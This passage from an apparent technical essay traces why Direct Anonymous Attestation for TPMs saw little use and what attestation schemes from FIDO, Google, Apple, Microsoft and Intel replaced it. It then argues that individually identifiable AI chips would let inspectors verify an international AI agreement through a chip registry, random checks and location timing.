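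DAA was also difficult for owners and programmers to use. An owner had to switch on the TPM in the computer's start-up settings and manage passwords for the chip and its keys. Dietrich found manufacturers had interpreted the DAA specification differently, so a program that worked with one chip could fail with another. For example, Infineon's TPM expected most values to be exactly 256 bytes long, while the emulator accepted other lengths. He could not get DAA to work at all on chips from Atmel and Winbond. He called the standard programming interface hardly accessible, even to developers who knew trusted computing.

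A single company using DAA on its own computers could have avoided most of these problems, but it had little reason to let those computers sign anonymously. Anonymity mattered most on the open internet, where DAA required chip makers, computer makers, issuers and verifiers to cooperate, and none of them gained much by adopting it first.

### The faults in the TPM 2.0 version

Doubts about security came later. Chen and Li published a proof that nobody could forge signatures made with the TPM 2.0 commands, but the proof was wrong.

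The security proof used a standard method. To show that an attacker cannot forge signatures, a cryptographer imagines a simulator that imitates the TPM without knowing its secret key. If the attacker can still forge a signature when dealing with the simulator, the two together can compute the secret key from the public key. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, so they conclude that no such attacker exists. The argument works only if the simulator can produce convincing signatures. As in Schnorr's protocol, it can do so by choosing the challenge c and the answer s first and computing the opening value from them. When the attacker then asks for the hash of the message and the opening value, the simulator returns c. It can do this because the proof treats the hash function as a source of random values that the simulator controls.

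In TPM 2.0, however, the host receives the opening value before it decides what to sign. It can have the chip hash a thousand different messages with the same opening value and then choose one. The simulator has to guess which message the host will choose and return c for that one, so it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. An attacker can use as many messages as he likes.

Nobody used this gap to forge a signature, but Camenisch and colleagues concluded that it seemed impossible to prove the original commands secure. The repair has the TPM mix a fresh random number into the hash when it signs. The host can then no longer fix the hash in advance, and the simulator can wait until it has the message. In the 2017 design, the TPM and the host create this number together so the TPM cannot hide information in it.

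The other fault was that a host could use the chip to raise any element it chose to the power of the secret key. Cryptographers call this a static Diffie-Hellman oracle. In the worst case, it reduces the key's strength from 128 bits to 85, so an attacker needs about 2^85 steps to find the key instead of 2^128. But that attack needs a very long sequence of powers, and the host must call the chip once for each. A chip that answered ten calls a second would supply about 315 million powers in a year, or roughly 2^28, which is far too few for the full reduction. The danger to anonymity is much more practical, because testing whether the chip made a particular old signature takes only one call.

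The changes that Camenisch and colleagues proposed in 2017 closed the oracle but did not address a third weakness, in the curve itself. In 2016 cryptographers reported better attacks on this family of curves, which left the TPM's 256-bit curve with about 96 bits of security even without the oracle. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, therefore wrote in *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) that nobody should use this curve any longer. The TPM specification also defines a 638-bit curve for ECDAA, but Svenda and colleagues did not find it in any of the firmware they examined. In practice, a TPM owner who wanted to use ECDAA had only the curve that FIDO advised against.

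Researchers continued to find problems. *A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2019) checked the standardised protocol with software that searches for attacks. The protocol was secure if no TPM was compromised, but a single compromised TPM could break the expected authentication and secrecy guarantees for all the others. This is a serious failing because the scheme gives each chip its own secret to stop one compromise from affecting the rest.

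Manufacturers also made mistakes implementing ECDAA. Svenda and colleagues found that in chips from Intel, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, signing time leaked information about the random number r. Since the chip's answer is s = r + c·tsk, anyone who learns r can compute the secret key tsk, and partial knowledge of r from enough signatures can also be enough. In three versions of its firmware, Nuvoton had protected ordinary elliptic-curve signatures against this attack but not ECDAA, which may indicate that the feature received little attention.

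These faults cannot have caused DAA's early failure. Researchers described the oracle in 2013, the gap in the proof in 2014 and the weakness of the curve in 2016, more than a decade after the Trusted Computing Group announced DAA. But the faults did give standards bodies a reason to drop a feature that had few users to defend it.

### How the web's login standard dropped ECDAA

WebAuthn is a standard that lets people log in to websites with a security key or a chip in their device. The security key or chip, called an authenticator, creates a new key pair for each website. When it registers the new key, it can attest to its make and model, so that a bank, for example, can insist on a model the bank considers secure.

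This attestation must not give websites a common identifier that they could use to track the user. FIDO's basic method gives the same attestation key to a set of identical authenticators, so it has the usual weakness of a shared key. With a Privacy CA, the authenticator would have to contact the authority for every new login key, and the authority would learn which websites each person used. FIDO therefore specified ECDAA as another option.

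FIDO's version removed much of the institutional problem. Each manufacturer could choose its own issuer and run the Join protocol in the factory, where the issuer could see that the device was genuine. No issuer had to run an online service. FIDO also required a separate issuer key for each model, so a website could identify the model from the key. It left out basenames to keep registrations unlinkable, and websites could exclude a compromised authenticator only if its secret key had become known. With a 256-bit curve, a signature took 356 bytes.

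In August 2018 a security company criticised the design severely. Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Security Concerns Surrounding WebAuthn* (2018) objected to the weak curve and to two choices that made mistakes by programmers more likely:

- ECDAA sent both coordinates of each point on the curve. If a program forgets to check that a point it receives is really on the curve, an attacker can send a false one and learn the secret key. Sending one coordinate and a sign avoids the problem.
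- It relied on fresh random numbers for each signature but did not say that they had to be cryptographically secure. If a device uses the same r twice, anyone can compute its secret key from the two answers. A similar mistake had exposed a signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3.

The company asked developers not to implement ECDAA until FIDO had revised it. It also passed on a report that FIDO had not yet implemented the algorithm. A month later it softened its tone and explained that it had listed design grievances, not critical vulnerabilities. FIDO did require manufacturers to check elliptic-curve points, but said so only in its certification documents. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2018), a July draft, already included the 2017 remedies for the Diffie-Hellman oracle and for dishonest TPMs. But these remedies could not help an authenticator that was itself an unrepaired TPM,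 because FIDO kept its algorithm compatible with existing chips.

The criticism nevertheless had an effect. In June 2019 Jones (2019) reported in a public discussion that the WebAuthn working group had decided not to register identifiers for ECDAA, "given its uncertain security state". Software uses these identifiers to indicate which algorithm it has used. In April 2020 a developer proposed removing ECDAA altogether in *Remove ECDAA?* (de Water, 2020), having found no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox or in FIDO's database of authenticators. Jones (2020) replied that ECDAA was unusable anyway without an identifier. On 27 May Google's Adam Langley deleted ECDAA from the draft standard in *Remove mentions of ECDAA* (Langley, 2020).

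The doubts about security and the lack of users reinforced each other. Developers had been told to wait for a better version, and the working group then removed the existing one because none had implemented it. But the doubts alone do not explain the outcome. Paragon Initiative Enterprises considered two of its three fixes very simple, and a browser maker or large bank that needed ECDAA could have pressed for the changes in the almost two years between the criticism and the removal.

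Websites may have had little use for Direct Anonymous Attestation, since a site that doesn't check what kind of authenticator a user has doesn't need an anonymous way to do so. According to notes from an identity workshop (Koiwai, *NEVER say WebAuthN is Hardware protected unless you check attestations!*), websites had barely implemented WebAuthn attestation in any form. Workshop notes are thin evidence, but these are consistent with the rest of the history.

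FIDO republished its algorithm in May 2022 as a Proposed Standard, which it describes as stable and suitable for reference. Manufacturers can still find a complete specification, but they can no longer use the algorithm with WebAuthn.

### Where the standards stand now

Another standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), came close to finishing a document on DAA in 2026. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a DAA issuer fits into the IETF's general framework for remote attestation. Liqun Chen, one of DAA's inventors, is a co-author. The draft had reached its working group's last call, the final round of comments before the group sends a document on for approval. Its authors last revised it on 2 March 2026, and it expired that September. An expired draft can be revived with a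 new version, so the expiry is more a sign of low priority than of rejection.

TPM makers no longer have to include DAA in chips for PCs. The Trusted Computing Group once required these chips to support ECDAA, its 256-bit curve and the Commit command, but dropped all three requirements in its 2020 revision. Nuvoton removed ECDAA from a later version of its firmware. Microsoft's firmware for Pluton, a security processor built into the main processor, listed ECDAA as supported but lacked the curve it needs. STMicroelectronics kept ECDAA. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target* (Collart, 2026), a certification document the company revised in May 2026, lists it as an optional package. A verifier can no longer assume that a new PC supports DAA.

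The move to post-quantum cryptography further weakens DAA's position. ECDAA depends on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could calculate. An attacker with one could derive the issuer's private keys from its public keys and create credentials for chips that do not exist. Giving TPMs a post-quantum algorithm for ordinary signatures would not solve this, because an ordinary signature reveals which key made it. Changing only the host's software would not solve it either, because the chip's part of DAA is a Schnorr proof, which has the same weakness. A post-quantum DAA would require manufacturers to add new functions to the chip for a feature that is now optional.

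### EPID as a comparison

Intel's EPID uses similar mathematics but had a very different history. Intel built it into its chipsets and processors and recommended it as the industry standard for devices on the internet of things. It was also the original method of remote attestation for SGX, Intel's system for protected code. For SGX, Intel made the processors, issued the credentials and ran the online service that checked the signatures. Software developers could send attestations to this service instead of implementing the cryptography and maintaining revocation lists themselves.

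Intel made EPID practical on its own hardware, even though EPID's revocation proofs make its signatures take more computation than basic DAA signatures. Complexity and slowness therefore don't explain why DAA was rarely used.

It is harder to say which of Intel's advantages mattered most. As a single company, Intel did not have to negotiate liability with other authorities or wait for someone else to certify its chips. It could also ensure that its chips and its verification service interpreted the protocol the same way, whereas Dietrich had to adapt his program to each manufacturer. SGX also created a demand for attestation that TPMs lacked, because many of its uses involve sending secrets to someone else's computer, and the sender first needs proof that the protected code is genuine.

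TPM 2.0 made signing fast, but there was still no widely used issuer and little demand from verifiers. FIDO let manufacturers act as issuers, but websites still did not ask for ECDAA. EPID was the only scheme with both a working issuer and verifiers who needed attestation, and the only one to come into wide use. This suggests that a fast chip and a willing issuer are not enough without verifiers who insist on attestation. However, there are too few cases to separate the effect of demand from that of having one company in control.

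Developers who used SGX needed remote attestation, and Intel offered it through EPID, so EPID's success does not show that anyone wanted anonymity either. These developers might have accepted identifiable chips just as readily, and Intel later introduced an alternative for data centres that does not use EPID.

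## What manufacturers deployed instead

The Privacy CA outlasted DAA. The Trusted Computing Group intended it to be an independent service, but on phones and PCs, the company behind the device or its operating system now acts as the authority. Makers of security keys use a cruder method, giving every device in a large batch the same attestation key. In data centres and networks, manufacturers have mostly given up anonymity and let each machine identify itself.

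The current WebAuthn standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), includes the Privacy CA under a new name, "Attestation CA". It can certify a new AIK for every login key. The standard also allows an Anonymization CA, which issues a fresh certificate for each login key, and basic attestation, its name for batch keys. Certificates from all three have the same format, so a website can't determine from the certificate alone how many devices it could have come from. The website can state a preference, but the device chooses the method.

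### One key for a batch of devices

In batch attestation, many devices of one model share a private attestation key and certificate, and each device signs its new login keys with that key. The website can identify the model and batch, but neither it nor the manufacturer can tell which device signed. Nobody has to run an extra server, and the device needs only ordinary signatures.

According to Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, all YubiKey 5 devices from one production batch share a certificate, and FIDO recommends at least 100,000 devices per certificate. Google set a similar rule for phones. The requirements for phone makers in Android's *Keys and Credentials* call for each attestation key to be shared by enough phones that nobody can use it to identify an individual phone. A maker can comply by using one key for a whole model until it has produced 100,000 units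 of that model.

A batch of this size hides a device better on a large website than on a small one. Suppose the owners of one batch are scattered evenly among a billion people. Someone who knows which batch a person's security key came from could narrow that person's account down to about a hundred possibilities on a website with a million accounts, and to one or two on a website with 10,000.

Some manufacturers made their batches too small. Google's Langley reported on a WebAuthn mailing list that some security keys did not seem to follow the 100,000 rule, although their makers claimed FIDO certification. Google expected Chrome to replace the certificates of such keys with random ones, which would protect the user but leave the website with no information about the device.

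### What one leaked batch key costs

As with any shared key, verifiers cannot exclude a thief who extracts a batch key without also rejecting every honest device in the batch. Ackermann (2019), in *Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks*, gives the example of a manufacturer that ships ten million devices with one key and has to write off all of them after a single leak. Under FIDO's policy of one key per 100,000 devices, a leak would affect 99,999 honest devices.

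The policy limits the damage from each leak. If an attacker again has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the key from any given device, a key shared by N devices leaks with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

For a manufacturer with ten million devices, this gives:

| Devices per key | Chance that a given key leaks | Average number of devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | About 950,000 |
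| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | Nearly all |

In this example, the manufacturer loses almost a tenth of its devices with batches of 100,000, but only the ten that attackers broke into with individual keys. The calculation assumes that attackers are equally interested in every device. Lindemann (2019) argued in the same discussion that a key shared by more devices is also a more attractive target, and wanted a limit of perhaps a few million devices per key. He thought ECDAA offered a better combination of privacy and security, but the WebAuthn working group removed it the following year.

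Lundberg objected that Ackermann had overstated the loss. A security key attests only when its owner registers it with a website, and the login keys it has already created remain safe, so the website has to distrust only registrations made after the leak. This helps owners a good deal if the website knows roughly when the leak happened. It helps less if a verifier requires a fresh attestation at every visit, because honest devices then fail the next check.

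The size of a batch also affects how quickly its key is revoked. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes Google's policy for leaked factory keys. Google finds leaks by analysing attestations, through reports from researchers, and sometimes on social media. It typically revokes the certificates within several days, but it considers the scale of the impact and usually waits if it can give the affected phones new keys first. A leaked key may therefore stay valid longer because many legitimate phones depend on it.

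### Short-lived certificates for Android phones

Google's replacement for batch keys, remote key provisioning, closely resembles a Privacy CA. Bires (2022) writes in *Upgrading Android Attestation* that Google made the change so that phones could recover after a compromise and factories would no longer handle private attestation keys, which could leak.

1. Each phone generates a lasting key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public half in the factory and uploads it to Google. The private half never leaves the phone.
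2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates a set of attestation keys and requests certificates for them. It signs the request with its factory key.
3. Google's servers check the signature and certify the attestation keys, generally for up to two months.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app. It requests more certificates when the old ones expire or its supply runs out.

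The factory key serves as an endorsement key, and the attestation keys are like AIKs. The phone keeps a supply of certificates, so it does not need Google's server for every attestation. This largely answers Camenisch's objection that a Privacy CA must always be online. Google also has a reason to pay for the service, since it needs trustworthy phones for its own platform.

An app developer who receives several attestations from one phone can presumably recognise the phone until its key changes, but two developers cannot use the key to match their records. This is similar to DAA with a base formed from the verifier's name and the date, except that the key can last up to two months.

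Google also limits the information available to its own servers. The server that checks a phone's factory key does not have access to the attestation keys in the request, and Bires concludes that Google cannot connect an attestation key with the phone that requested it. This protects privacy better than a Privacy CA that records which key belongs to which phone. However, Google runs all the servers, and a phone's owner cannot check that they remain separate. The blind certificates Camenisch proposed in 2004 would have enforced the separation through cryptography.

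Short certificate lifetimes make it easier to exclude a phone without keeping such a record. If Google knows that a particular phone runs compromised software, it can stop issuing certificates to that phone, and the existing ones expire within about two months. If a stolen attestation key appears in circulation, Google can revoke its certificate without knowing which phone the key came from. According to Android's documentation, a revocation can target a single device.

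The change took longer than Google had planned. Bires announced that phones would have to support the new system from Android 13, but Android's later documentation describes it as optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 use it exclusively, and older phones with factory keys cannot switch to new ones in the same way. Birgisson (2023) still described Android's attestation for WebAuthn as a batch scheme, in which two login keys from one phone show the same attestation key, which the phone shares with the rest of its batch. The 2026 WebAuthn standard also classes Android's attestation as basic attestation.

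### Apple and Microsoft as authorities

Apple certified each login key separately. WebKit's *Meet Face ID and Touch ID for the Web* introduced this system, Apple Anonymous Attestation, for iOS 14 in 2020. According to the article, the device sends Apple's server the public login key and a hash of the registration data, and the server returns a certificate for that key alone. The website learns that a genuine Apple device took part, but not which model. Each website receives a different certificate, so websites can't link a device's registrations by comparing certificates.

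The hash also hides the website from Apple. Its input includes a random challenge that the website has just chosen, so Apple cannot identify the website by hashing a list of likely names. FIDO had worried that a Privacy CA would learn which websites each person used, and this design mostly prevents this.

Apple's server must have some way to recognise a genuine device, but WebKit does not explain it. WebKit promises that the server stores neither the public key nor the hash, but users have to trust Apple on this. If Apple keeps the promise, it cannot look up the certificates it issued to a device that later turns out to be compromised, and can only refuse to issue more. WebKit points out that this is still better than a batch key, because one compromised device does not affect the others.

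Apple may have stopped using this system. An Apple engineer wrote in *Rip out attestation related things for WebAuthn* (Pascoe, 2023) that WebKit no longer used its attestation code, and a colleague removed part of it in January 2025. This evidence is weak because the request concerned only one interface file, and the 2026 WebAuthn standard still defines Apple's format. Google had also considered a different authority, run by the browser, that would hide a security key's properties from websites, but Bradley (2020) noted that nobody had built it.

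Windows PCs come closest to the original Privacy CA design because they use the same TPMs and the same two kinds of key, and Microsoft issues the AIK certificates. Microsoft could therefore link each AIK to its endorsement key, as an independent Privacy CA could. Unlike an independent authority, Microsoft does not need to earn money from the service, because it already sells the operating system.

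### Devices that give their serial numbers

The same companies offer identifiable attestation to organisations. In FIDO's version, called enterprise attestation, a security key's certificate can contain a serial number. An employer can then accept only the keys it issued and reject an identical one that an employee bought. W3C treats this as an exception that the browser or the security key has to allow for a particular website, so an ordinary website cannot obtain the serial number just by requesting it.

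Apple's Managed Device Attestation lets an organisation check the phones and computers it manages. Apple's server issues a certificate with the device's serial number, a second unique hardware identifier and its software versions. One threat this addresses is a compromised device that sends another device's identifiers, which an anonymous attestation could not expose. Apple leaves out both identifiers under User Enrollment, the mode it designed for employees' own devices. The organisation still learns that the device is genuine and what software it runs.

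Android has a similar restriction. Android's *Key and ID attestation* describes how a phone can prove its serial number or its IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. Messeri's *DPM*, a change to Android's source code, limited such requests to software that controls the whole phone on an organisation's behalf, because the identifiers are sensitive. Messeri's *API for individual attestation* applied the same conditions to attestation certificates that are unique to one phone.

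### Intel's switch from EPID to per-platform certificates

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025. SGX now supports only attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm.

In the new system, Intel certifies a separate key for each platform, meaning a server and its processors. This key certifies another key on the same platform, which signs the attestations. Intel supplies the certificates and revocation lists, and customers use them to build their own verification services. A verifier can recognise a platform by its certificate and reject the platform if Intel has revoked that certificate. The verifier needs no proofs about other revoked chips, so a long revocation list no longer slows down honest platforms as it did with EPID.

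Using ECDSA signatures removes the platforms' anonymity but has little downside for verifiers. Armin, a developer on Intel's support forum, mentioned in passing that ECDSA meant giving up some privacy guarantees, but was more concerned with whether Intel's server could still check the signatures. The answer was that it could not, and that service providers had to check them themselves.

Intel said in a 2022 support article that it had dropped EPID from newer data centre processors mainly because customers preferred ECDSA, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. They apparently cared more about this independence than about concealing a lasting identity.

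### Why network equipment has no anonymity

Attestation for routers and switches began from the assumption that a device's identity does not need to be hidden. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how a network operator can use TPMs to check its equipment. It covers only "non-privacy-preserving applications", so manufacturers can do without a Privacy CA. The IETF published it as an informational document, not an Internet standard.

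Each device leaves the factory with one key for its identity and another for attestations. The certificates for both keys contain the device's serial number. The underlying IEEE standard for device identity makes the serial number optional, but Fedorkow and colleagues require it so that operators can track their equipment more easily. Operators can install their own identity keys alongside the manufacturer's.

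The serial number also stops a compromised router from passing off a clean router's attestation as its own. The compromised router could open a connection with its own identity key and then forward the attestation, which would have a valid signature and a clean software record. The verifier therefore checks that the certificates for the connection and the attestation give the same identity and come from the same manufacturer. An anonymous attestation would need some other way to tie the signature to the connection.

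Fedorkow and colleagues discuss privacy, but mainly that of the people whose traffic passes through the equipment. To protect them, the operator needs to know which device it has and what software that device runs. The device itself, they write, "may not have a right to keep its identity secret". They see one reason to keep the attestations confidential, because a list of software versions would help an attacker look for known vulnerabilities.

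### How the systems compare

| System | Who knows the lasting identity | What the verifier sees | How many devices look alike | How one bad device is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO batch key | Nobody can tell it from the attestation | Model and batch | At least 100,000 under FIDO's rule | Verifiers reject the batch key, and new registrations fail for the whole batch |
| Older Android phones | Nobody can tell it from the attestation | Batch, and the state of the phone | About 100,000, or every unit of a rarer model | Google revokes the batch key, which affects every phone that has it |
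| Android remote key provisioning | Google's checking server | A key for one app, valid for up to two months | Many, but one app can recognise a phone until its key changes | Google stops issuing certificates, or revokes one key |
| Apple Anonymous Attestation | Probably Apple, when it issues the certificate | A new certificate for each login key | All Apple devices with the feature | Apple can refuse new certificates |
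| Windows PC with an AIK certificate | Microsoft | An AIK, and the make of the TPM | All PCs with the same kind of TPM, unless an AIK is reused | Microsoft can refuse or revoke certificates |
| FIDO enterprise attestation | Manufacturer and employer | A serial number | One | Employer removes the security key from its list |
| Apple Managed Device Attestation | Apple and the organisation | A serial number, except under User Enrollment | One, or many under User Enrollment | Organisation stops trusting the device |
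| Intel per-platform certificate | Intel and every verifier | A certificate for one platform | One | Intel adds the platform to a revocation list |
| Network equipment | Manufacturer and operator | A serial number | One | Operator rejects the serial number |

Batch keys are the only method in the table that hides a device from its own manufacturer, as DAA was meant to do. Google is phasing them out because they make revocation so disruptive. The newer systems hide a device from verifiers, but the owner has to trust the operator. This may be a small concession on a phone, because Apple or Google already supplies the operating system, which could reveal the phone's identity in other ways. The TCG's designers, however, were worried about an extra party that the owner had no other reason to trust.

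### Who owns the device

Manufacturers generally kept anonymity where a device stands for one person, and accepted identification where an organisation owns the devices. Apple is the clearest example because it does both with the same hardware. A website gets no identifier. An employer gets the serial number of a phone it owns, but not the serial number of an employee's own phone that it manages. The employer is the verifier in both cases, so what matters is who owns the phone. The Trusted Computing Group made a similar distinction in its 2024 advice on endorsement keys.

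Intel is a partial exception. Its consumer processors with SGX also used EPID, but the replacements it recommended are not anonymous. Intel designed the new system around what data centre operators wanted, which left personal computer users without anonymous attestation.

The servers are also unusual because the owner and the verifier are often different organisations. An employer checking its own laptops, or a network operator checking its own routers, learns nothing new from a serial number. A cloud company that rents out servers with SGX gives its customers certificates that identify individual machines, and a customer who collected enough certificates could start to count the company's servers. Cloud companies accepted this, but they choose their customers and can decide which machines each one uses.

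## The case for AI chips that inspectors can identify one by one

Most proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI start with the chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few factories can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production, and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

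*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors. The first is to check that declared chips do what their owners claim, and the second is to check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would approach the second task by following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

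Inspectors can follow a chip from factory to data centre only if they can tell it apart from other chips of the same model. American politicians are now asking for this. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's demand that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

### Chips that never report

A TPM verifier has to guard against software that imitates a chip. If no genuine chip attests, the verifier declines to provide the service and loses little. Owners want the service, so they have a reason to let their chips attest.

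An arms-control inspector also has to worry about genuine chips that never attest. A state that breaks an agreement wants its hidden chips to have no contact with inspectors, and those chips can train a model without signing an attestation. Suppose a state has bought 100,000 chips and 97,000 of them attest. All the signatures are valid, and an inspector can't tell from them that 3,000 chips are missing.

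Inspectors can discover that chips are missing only if they know how many exist. A total is enough to show that 3,000 are missing, provided no chip has answered twice. A list with an identifier for each chip also shows which 3,000 are missing, and when and where each last reported.

Baker and colleagues cite the history of arms control as evidence that rival powers can cooperate against a shared danger. The closest arms control precedent for a chip registry is New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. Each intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber under the treaty had a unique identifier. The two sides exchanged data on these weapons twice a year and notified each other of changes. Inspectors could read the identifiers during visits and compare them with the declared data. A missile that was missing from the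 list, or at the wrong base, would have been evidence of a violation.

The comparison has limits. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, while a single large data centre can hold 100,000 chips. Chips are also much smaller than missiles and easier to move. But a chip can prove its identity over a network, whereas somebody had to go and read the mark that identified a missile.

### The identities AI chips already have

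NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, already gives its graphics processing units (GPUs) something very like a TPM's endorsement key. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by Edgeless Systems, which sells software for protected computing, each H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses at production, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the fused key as the basis for checking the GPU's identity in both the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successor, Blackwell.

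A GPU attests much as a TPM does, and the verifier turns its signed evidence into a list of findings. The customer can run the verifier's software or use NVIDIA's online service, which signs the result so that others can rely on it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* specifies what the list contains. Several items would help an inspector but could also reveal something the owner would prefer to keep private:

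| Item in the result | Use to an inspector | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Universal entity ID | Matches the chip with a registry entry | All results that concern the same chip |
| Hardware model | Separates powerful chips from weak ones | What the owner bought |
| Driver and firmware versions | Shows whether the chip runs approved software | Which known vulnerabilities it may have |
| Certificate status | Shows whether NVIDIA has revoked the chip's certificate | Little |
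| Connections to switches (optional) | Shows which chips can work closely together | Part of the cluster's layout |

An older version of the format also includes a second identifier, the GPU's UUID. The format has no pseudonymous mode.

Anyone who receives the result can read it, and NVIDIA often sees the underlying evidence. According to the privacy notice for its online service, NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses, each device's unique identity and the certificates that identify it, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. Using another company's service may not avoid this, since Intel's verification service checks the evidence from its own processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. A customer who runs the verifier locally keeps the evidence, but the software still checks with NVIDIA whether the certificates remain valid. Such a query normally names the certificate, so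 NVIDIA could learn which chip the customer was checking.

Other parts of an AI cluster have identities too. The trays that hold NVIDIA's network switches contain a TPM with an attestation key that the company certifies before delivery. Each manufacturing facility has its own certificate authorities, so the certificates may show where NVIDIA provisioned a tray. Separate security chips in NVIDIA's equipment also have certificates, which an administrator can read through the ordinary management interfaces. NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else on these chips (NVIDIA, 2025).

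Under an agreement, this restriction would force China to rely on an American company to say which chips are genuine, and the United States would have the same problem with chips certified by a Chinese company. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data centre hardware, could solve this problem. It lets one device hold identity certificates from several parties at once, each with its own root key, and serve attestations to several verifiers. An inspectorate could then certify every chip itself, although it would need a separate revocation list to exclude a chip permanently.

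### What a registry makes possible

A registry would begin at the factory, where inspectors record the public key and model of each finished chip. They add the chip's location when it arrives at a data centre, and update the entry when the owner moves, sells or destroys it. At any time, every chip on the list should be in one of four groups:

chips produced = chips installed + chips in storage or transit + chips destroyed + chips missing.

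Inspectors can check the first three groups and calculate the fourth. For chips already in use, they would have to start from sales records, owners' declarations and visits. Scher and colleagues expect this to take a joint effort by police and intelligence agencies, drawing on power consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors cannot use the registry to find a chip that nobody entered, so the registry also depends on monitoring every factory that can make advanced chips.

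**Chips that report twice.** A state with 15,000 chips could declare 10,000 at each of two sites and move 5,000 between them before each visit. If the chips attested anonymously, inspectors would receive 10,000 valid signatures at both sites. If the chips had lasting identities, inspectors would see that 5,000 keys had appeared twice. Visiting both sites at once would not solve the problem for anonymous chips, because a chip can sign for both sites within a second if someone forwards the messages.

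When a chip stops reporting, inspectors can use its registry entry to find the site that had it last. They can then examine that site's maintenance records and camera footage and question its staff. If they knew only that a national total had an unexplained gap, they would not know which site to investigate.

**Random inspections.** Inspectors can pick entries from the registry and ask to see those particular chips. If they instead picked from the chips on the data centre floor, they would never find a missing one, however many they examined. With m chips missing from a registry of N, a random sample of n entries includes at least one missing chip with a probability of about

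1 − (1 − m/N)^n.

If 5,000 chips are missing from a registry of 100,000, inspectors who check about 60 at random have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. For the same chance, they must check about 300 if 1,000 are missing and 3,000 if only 100 are. Random checks are therefore good at detecting a diversion on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider, thousands of chips running for months, but not the loss of a few dozen. They work only if the owner cannot substitute another chip for the one selected, so each chip needs its own identity.

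To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. The signature has to identify the chip, or a different chip near the server could answer for it.

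If a chip is compromised, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate without affecting those of other chips. NVIDIA's format allows both permanent revocation and a temporary hold. A hold produces a warning and could suit a chip under investigation.

Revocation is less useful to an inspector than to a TPM verifier. A bank, for example, can protect itself by rejecting a rogue chip, but a state can keep using an AI chip after its certificate is revoked, and may prefer to do so because inspectors no longer expect the chip to report. The registry would therefore have to treat a revoked chip as unaccounted for until inspectors had found it or confirmed its destruction.

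### Tracking exported chips

The United States is closer to tracking the chips it exports than to a registry under an international agreement. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that it presented as optional. Customers install a program on their servers, and the service shows them an inventory of their GPUs by site. It also checks the integrity of Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips daily through NVIDIA's attestation service. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 without this cryptographic check, so a dishonest owner might be able to alter the program to report a chip that is no longer at the site.

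On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company wants to combat smuggling and diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that the tool checks a GPU's identity as well as its location. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). NVIDIA will also send inspectors for on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

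The company gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is what export controls require. A check that imprecise would not reveal that someone had moved a chip from a declared data centre to a secret one elsewhere in the same city.

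The tool also depends on the customer installing it. It cannot monitor chips that a smuggler diverts before they reach a data centre, so NVIDIA would have to compare the chips that report with the chips it sold. Because the company has both lists, it is better placed than most to notice a missing chip.

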